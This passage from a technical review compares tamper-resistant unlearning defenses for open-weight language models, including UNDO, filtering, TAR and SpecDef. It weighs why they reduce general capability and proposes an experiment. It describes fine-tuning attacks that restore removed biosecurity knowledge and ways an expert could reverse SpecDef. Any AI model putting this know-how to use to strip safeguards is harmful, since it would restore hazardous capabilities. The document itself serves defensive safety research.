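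### Distillation after unlearning

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so a developer can't apply it to a finished model. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, looked for a way to get similar resistance with less compute. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with an unwanted skill to match the outputs of a model that had never seen the relevant data. Their answers became almost indistinguishable, but the first model still relearned the skill much faster than the second could learn it. A student that started from random weights and trained on the same outputs learned the skill about as slowly as the teacher. Matching the teacher's outputs therefore isn't enough to prevent fast relearning if the model keeps its old weights as a starting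 point.

Starting from random weights is expensive, so their method, UNDO, only partly destroys the old ones:

1. Suppress the unwanted skill with an ordinary unlearning method.
2. Damage the weights by shrinking them and adding noise: θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N.
3. Train the damaged model to imitate the unlearned one, until it reaches 95% of that model's score on the skills to be kept or has gone through the training data once.

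N is a set of random weights like those of an untrained network. α sets how much of the old model to destroy, from nothing at 0 to everything at 1, and β sets the size of the noise. Changing β made little difference, and shrinking the weights without adding noise also worked.

### What more noise buys

Lee and colleagues varied α from 0.1 to 0.8 in two small experiments. They tried to make a 100-million-parameter model forget Korean but keep English, and a 300-million-parameter model forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

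More noise gave more resistance but took longer to repair. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in proportion to the computation, and even an α of 0.2 made a noticeable difference. For arithmetic, α had to reach about 0.55 before resistance improved meaningfully. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computation that retraining took. The attacks lasted 500 steps, far fewer than the longest attacks on the filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models.

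Retained ability changes less along this curve, because the repair normally continues until the model reaches a fixed score. That score is relative to the unlearned model, though, which may already be worse than the original. In the arithmetic experiment, unlearning alone lowered accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 79.5%. A student that just reached the target would score

0.95 × 79.5% ≈ 75.5%

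This is 12 points below the original model, and 8 of those points come from the unlearning. In the language experiment, unlearning hardly affected English.

The result was less impressive on a real model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. With α at 0.25, the model resisted relearning better than with unlearning alone, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to insufficient repair, because the distillation used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that keeping general ability takes much more compute.

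### The price of training again

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models under a $476,000 computing contract, and each full run took about five days on 128 GPUs. Filtering adds very little to the cost for a developer who is already planning to train a model. A developer who discovers a new hazard after training would have to pay for the whole run again, or for most of it if they used UNDO at its strongest settings.

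The exception is a developer who already plans to distill a large model into a smaller one for release, as is common. Lee and colleagues point out that unlearning the large model first would then add little to the cost. The smaller model would start from fresh weights.

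## Why capability is lost: the competing explanations and their tests

There are three main explanations for why defended models lose general capability, and each predicts a different pattern of losses.

One possible explanation is that hazardous and harmless subjects rely on some of the same knowledge. A model that no longer understands how viruses replicate will probably also do worse on questions about vaccines. If this is the main cause, the loss should be largest in subjects closely related to the hazardous one and smaller in less related subjects. It should also appear when a method suppresses a subject without making it hard to relearn.

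Another explanation is that the loss is a side effect of the extra training. Long fine-tuning on narrow data can make a model worse at everything else, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. If this explanation is right, ordinary fine-tuning on the same data for the same number of steps should do about as much harm, and better training settings or broader data should reduce the harm.

Resistance itself might also reduce general capability. A model may learn virology using the same internal features (patterns in its activations) that it uses for law and arithmetic, so blocking harmful learning would have to change features that other subjects rely on. If so, more resistant models should lose more capability even when the data and the number of training steps stay fixed.

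All three could be partly true of the same model.

### Damage by subject

The best measurements by subject come from Glarou and Jaggi, who suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. The table shows how much each method raised their largest model's loss on correct answers, compared with a model trained on unfiltered data. Both the RMU and suppression methods also included filtering.

| Method | Medicine | Biology | General subjects | Medical fine-tuning needed to undo it |
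|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering alone | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 million tokens |
| RMU after pretraining | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 0.15 million tokens |
| Suppression during pretraining | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 million tokens |

Every method did the most damage to medicine, then biology, then everything else, as the shared-knowledge explanation predicts. The table is also evidence against the idea that resistance itself causes capability loss. Suppression took 14 times as much fine-tuning to undo as RMU, but it did the same damage to general subjects and only about half as much to biology.

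TAR doesn't fit this pattern. Tamirisa and colleagues' retain score leaves out the subjects related to the safeguard, so the biosecurity model's 12.6-point loss was in subjects where shared knowledge should matter least. In the RippleBench tests, a TAR model also had low accuracy at every distance from the hazardous topics. Cell biology in the forget set might explain some loss in nutrition or psychology, but it can hardly explain a loss in law.

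Shared features are harder to test than shared knowledge, because two subjects with no facts in common could still depend on the same weights. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that suppression early in pretraining may damage such features, since the model hasn't yet separated medicine from other subjects. They didn't measure the overlap and leave the analysis of internal representations to future work. One could test this explanation by comparing the gradients for two subjects before applying a defense, then checking whether the subjects with the most similar gradients lose the most capability.

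One of their experiments does suggest that some resistance comes from damaging nearby knowledge. When they suppressed only the medical words in each document instead of the whole document, the model lost less biology knowledge but was also easier to retrain on medicine. The differences were small, and they note that errors in labeling the medical words could explain part of the lower resistance.

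### Forgetting and other side effects

CTRL is the clearest case of a training side effect, because fine-tuning without the defense did similar damage. Hossain and colleagues also repeated the test without solved examples in the prompt, so the models had nothing to copy. The CTRL model still scored only 8% on MMLU-Pro, and the model fine-tuned without the defense scored 3%, both below random guessing.

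They call this catastrophic forgetting, but the models may not have forgotten many facts. Some of the CTRL model's answers just repeated the word "assistant" or a list of options, which suggests it had lost the ability to answer in a usable form. O'Brien and colleagues open their paper with a passage from Jain and colleagues (2023), who argue that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" and leaves the underlying capabilities in place. If that happened here, a short round of ordinary training should restore much of the lost score. TAR's gain in economics after harmless fine-tuning is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

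Ordinary forgetting can't explain all of TAR's capability loss. The models trained at tamper-resistance weights of 1 and 4 differed by 7.8 points on the retain questions. As far as the paper shows, they were trained on the same data for the same number of updates, so forgetting should have affected them about equally.

But training details can matter a lot even when the data and the objective stay the same. Optimizers such as AdamW keep running averages of past gradients and use them to scale each new step. Glarou and Jaggi compared two setups, one where ordinary training and suppression shared a set of averages and one where each had its own. The table shows the results for a model with 224 million parameters.

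| Optimizer averages | Rise in general loss | Rise in biology loss | Fine-tuning needed to undo it, relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.09 | 54.10 | 2.5 times |
| Separate | 0.09 | 2.02 | 3.4 times |

A rise of 54 in loss is very large, since a model that gave every Llama-3 token equal probability would have a loss of only 11.76. Using separate averages prevented nearly all of this damage and also increased resistance, so resistance didn't require the damage.

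TAR adds its resistance and retain gradients and passes the sum to a single optimizer, which keeps only one set of averages. Keeping a separate set for each gradient might reduce TAR's capability loss. This is speculative, because in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment sharing the averages mainly damaged capability in biology, while TAR's damage is broad.

### Does the loss rise with resistance?

Glarou and Jaggi found that stronger suppression eventually adds damage but little resistance, but they varied only the size of the suppression steps. They always began suppression 60% of the way through pretraining and took one suppression step for every 20 ordinary steps.

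The extra damage therefore comes from the suppression steps, not the ordinary training around them, but it keeps growing after resistance levels off. The trade-off improved with model size, so any unavoidable conflict between resistance and capability seems to weaken as models grow, at least at these small scales.

The choice of objective matters too. In their smallest model, gradient ascent gave a better trade-off than six alternatives, including maximum entropy, TAR's objective. Tamirisa and colleagues had found maximum entropy better for TAR, so the best objective probably depends on the rest of the method.

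Comparisons between finished defenses show that greater tamper resistance accompanies greater capability loss. Casper and colleagues observe that methods that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to cause major losses of general knowledge and fluency. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports how many fine-tuning steps different models needed to exceed 60% on the WMDP biosecurity questions. The table shows these results at one learning rate beside the MT-Bench grades from the earlier comparison of eight unlearning methods.

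| Method | Steps to exceed 60% | MT-Bench grade before attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 20 | 7.8 |
| ELM | 23 | 7.6 |
| Circuit breaking | 23 | 7.6 |
| RMU | 30 | 6.8 |
| RepNoise | 30 | 7.1 |
| TAR | 66 | 1.2 |
| Gradient difference | 70 | 1.3 |

The two columns come from different studies, which name slightly different versions of Llama-3, so the models may not be identical. Still, the two methods that took longest to undo were the only two that ruined the model's writing.

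Loss of fluency could be a cause of tamper resistance rather than a result of it. A badly damaged model may be slow to relearn virology because it has to relearn how to answer questions at all. This could explain why gradient difference, an ordinary unlearning method with no special mechanism for resisting fine-tuning, lasted as long as TAR.

### What the theorems establish

Formal results from 2026, including those in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, show that a developer can change how fast a model learns without changing anything it currently does. If these results hold, slowing an attacker does not in itself require any loss of capability.

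Let L(θ) be the attacker's loss for a model with weights θ. Assume that the attacker uses plain gradient descent with step size η, and that an invertible matrix A changes the weights without changing the loss:

L(Aθ) = L(θ) for every θ

1. Differentiating both sides gives ∇L(Aθ) = (A⁻¹)ᵀ ∇L(θ).
2. An attacker who starts from the changed weights Aθ therefore moves to Aθ − η(A⁻¹)ᵀ ∇L(θ).
3. Multiplying by A⁻¹ translates this step back into the original weights:

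θ_new = θ − η · P · ∇L(θ), where P = A⁻¹(A⁻¹)ᵀ

The original model and the changed one behave identically at release, but the matrix P rescales each step of the attack. Suppose a tiny model's output is the product of two weights, u and v. Multiplying u by 10 and dividing v by 10 leaves the output the same, but in terms of the original weights, the attacker's steps in u become 100 times smaller and those in v become 100 times larger. A learning rate that suits one weight will be far too large or too small for the other.

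The same reasoning explains why removing information doesn't guarantee resistance. If the last layer of a network gives the same output for every input, that output contains no information about the right answer. But the features in earlier layers may still be intact, and the paper constructs a case in which one training step restores the capability.

The paper's rescaling experiment used models that O'Brien and colleagues trained. After 293 steps of fine-tuning, the strongly filtered model scored 45.3% on held-out biosecurity questions and the unfiltered model scored 60.0%. Rescaling the filtered model before fine-tuning raised its score to 54.0%, and rescaling the unfiltered model lowered its score to 42.7%. The paper concludes that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance after accounting for rescaling. That conclusion goes too far on this evidence, because the rescaled filtered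 model still scored six points below the unfiltered model without rescaling, and the original attacks ran for up to 10,000 steps.

Rosati and colleagues use the same freedom to build a defense called SpecDef. It greatly increases the largest singular values of a few weight matrices (how strongly they stretch certain inputs), then inserts layers that cancel the effect on the output. Under assumptions about how the network's layers combine, they prove a lower bound on the curvature of the loss (how quickly its slope changes) that grows with these singular values. When curvature is high, large steps make training diverge, so an attacker has to take tiny ones. With the best standard method for smooth convex losses, the number of steps that guarantees success grows with the square root of the maximum curvature.

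SpecDef is the strongest evidence that resistance to ordinary fine-tuning need not reduce capability. Even when it multiplied the singular values by a billion, scores on MMLU, Winogrande, ARC and HellaSwag changed by no more than a point, and perplexity was nearly unchanged. With a multiplier of 10,000, every attempt to restore an unlearned Llama model's biology knowledge diverged within a few dozen steps at all five learning rates tested.

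SpecDef doesn't solve the practical problem, and it gives little security against an expert. It changes how the model learns anything, so it slows all fine-tuning, including a hospital's. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who understands the change can restore fast training by making the model larger, with an overhead that grows linearly with model size. They also prove that, for networks with bounded inputs and well-behaved nonlinear parts, changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise the curvature without limit. In their view, any defense that works by slowing convergence therefore has the same weakness.

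So the theorems rule out only the strong claim that slowing an attacker must reduce capability. Resistance that an expert can't easily reverse might still require changing what the model computes, and the theorems don't establish how much that would reduce general ability. Casper and colleagues also suggest that there may be fundamental limits to how deeply training can remove knowledge from a finished model.

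### The analogy with image classifiers

In an appendix, Tamirisa and colleagues compare TAR's balance between resistance and capability to the trade-off between robustness and performance in vision models. A robust image classifier still labels a picture correctly after someone makes small changes to it, but training for this often lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a well-known argument for this trade-off. In a version with made-up numbers, each picture contains one strong clue, equal to +1 or −1, that matches the correct label 95% of the time. Each picture also contains 1,000 faint clues, each of which leans toward the label by 0.1 on average, with random noise of standard deviation 1. A classifier that averages the faint clues is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every clue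 by 0.2 reverses that average, while the strong clue keeps its sign. To withstand the attack, a classifier must rely on the strong clue, which lowers its accuracy to 95%.

Later work questioned whether this trade-off is unavoidable for real images. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that pictures of different classes in common datasets differ by more than the attacker can change, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust. They attributed the trade-off seen in practice to training methods. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, improved robustness by adding 500,000 unlabeled pictures to a standard dataset. Data and training methods therefore account for at least some of the trade-off.

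The analogy with TAR is fairly weak. In the image example, the classifier's accuracy depends on the same features that the attacker can reverse. TAR is supposed to resist training on virology while staying accurate on law, and these goals conflict only if both subjects depend on the same model weights. The analogy assumes this overlap, which nobody has measured. Tamirisa et al. also base it on just two settings of the tamper-resistance loss weight. The responses to the image example may be more useful here, because they suggest trying broader retain data and better training methods before concluding that the loss is unavoidable.

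### The explanations against the cases

| Case | Main observation | Explanation it favors |
|---|---|---|
| TAR, random mapping only | Lost 7.6 points with little lasting resistance | Side effects |
| TAR, higher resistance weight | Lost 7.8 more points with the same number of updates | Resistance, or too strong a gradient |
| RepNoise on Llama-3 | Lost 5 points on MMLU with weak resistance | Shared knowledge or side effects |
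| CTRL | Plain fine-tuning did similar damage | Side effects |
| Booster and TAR-V | Tuning for resistance usually reduced the loss | Side effects |
| SEAM on Llama-3.1 | Lost 6.3 points, with no plain fine-tuning control | Undecided |
| Pretraining filter | Little loss, with some resistance to long attacks | Not resistance |
| Suppression during pretraining | Loss was largest near medicine and outgrew resistance | Shared knowledge and too strong a gradient |
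| SpecDef | Almost no loss, but slowed all fine-tuning | Not resistance |

Side effects of the training explain more cases of capability loss than any other explanation. The best evidence that resistance itself reduces capability is that models trained with TAR lose more capability when the tamper-resistance term has a higher weight, but this could also mean that the gradient was stronger than it needed to be, as in the pretraining experiments.

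### An experiment that would separate them

A direct test would be to train several copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR's second stage, leaving out random mapping so that its damage doesn't affect the results. Every copy would get the same 750 updates on the same data in the same order, and only the tamper-resistance weight λ would vary, for example 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, with three random seeds per value. The resistance and retain gradients should have separate running averages in the optimizer, so that raising λ doesn't also weaken the influence of the retain data.

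Let A(λ, s) be the accuracy on subject s after training at weight λ, and A_orig(s) the original model's accuracy. The total loss then splits into two parts:

A_orig(s) − A(λ, s) = [A_orig(s) − A(0, s)] + [A(0, s) − A(λ, s)]

The first bracket is the effect of ordinary training on the retain data, and the second is the effect of adding the resistance gradient. If ordinary training causes most of the loss, the first bracket will be large. If shared knowledge is the main cause, the second will be large for biology and small for law. If resistance itself reduces capability, the second will grow with λ in every subject, and so will the number of steps an attacker needs.

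The second bracket still combines suppressing the knowledge with making it hard to relearn. To separate the two, an extra set of models could be trained with the same entropy gradient computed on the unattacked model, with no simulated fine-tuning. If those models lost as much capability but could easily relearn the knowledge, suppression would explain the loss.

The tests should include MT-Bench and GSM8K for written answers, and a comparison of answer probabilities to help show how much knowledge remains. Single MMLU subjects have too few questions to detect small differences, so the tests would need to group them by their distance from biology. The attacks should also cover several learning rates, because when Rosati and colleagues tested TAR, it held for 510 steps at the lowest rate but failed within about 130 steps on average at each of the other four.

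Finally, each model should be fine-tuned on a harmless subject that it doesn't know well. A model that learned this subject as slowly as virology would be hard to train in general, and its resistance to learning virology could be a result of the damage.

The twelve runs with λ above zero would require 576,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning, which is a lot of compute for a university group but little compared with pretraining a leading model. Starting with the three runs at zero would take the least compute.
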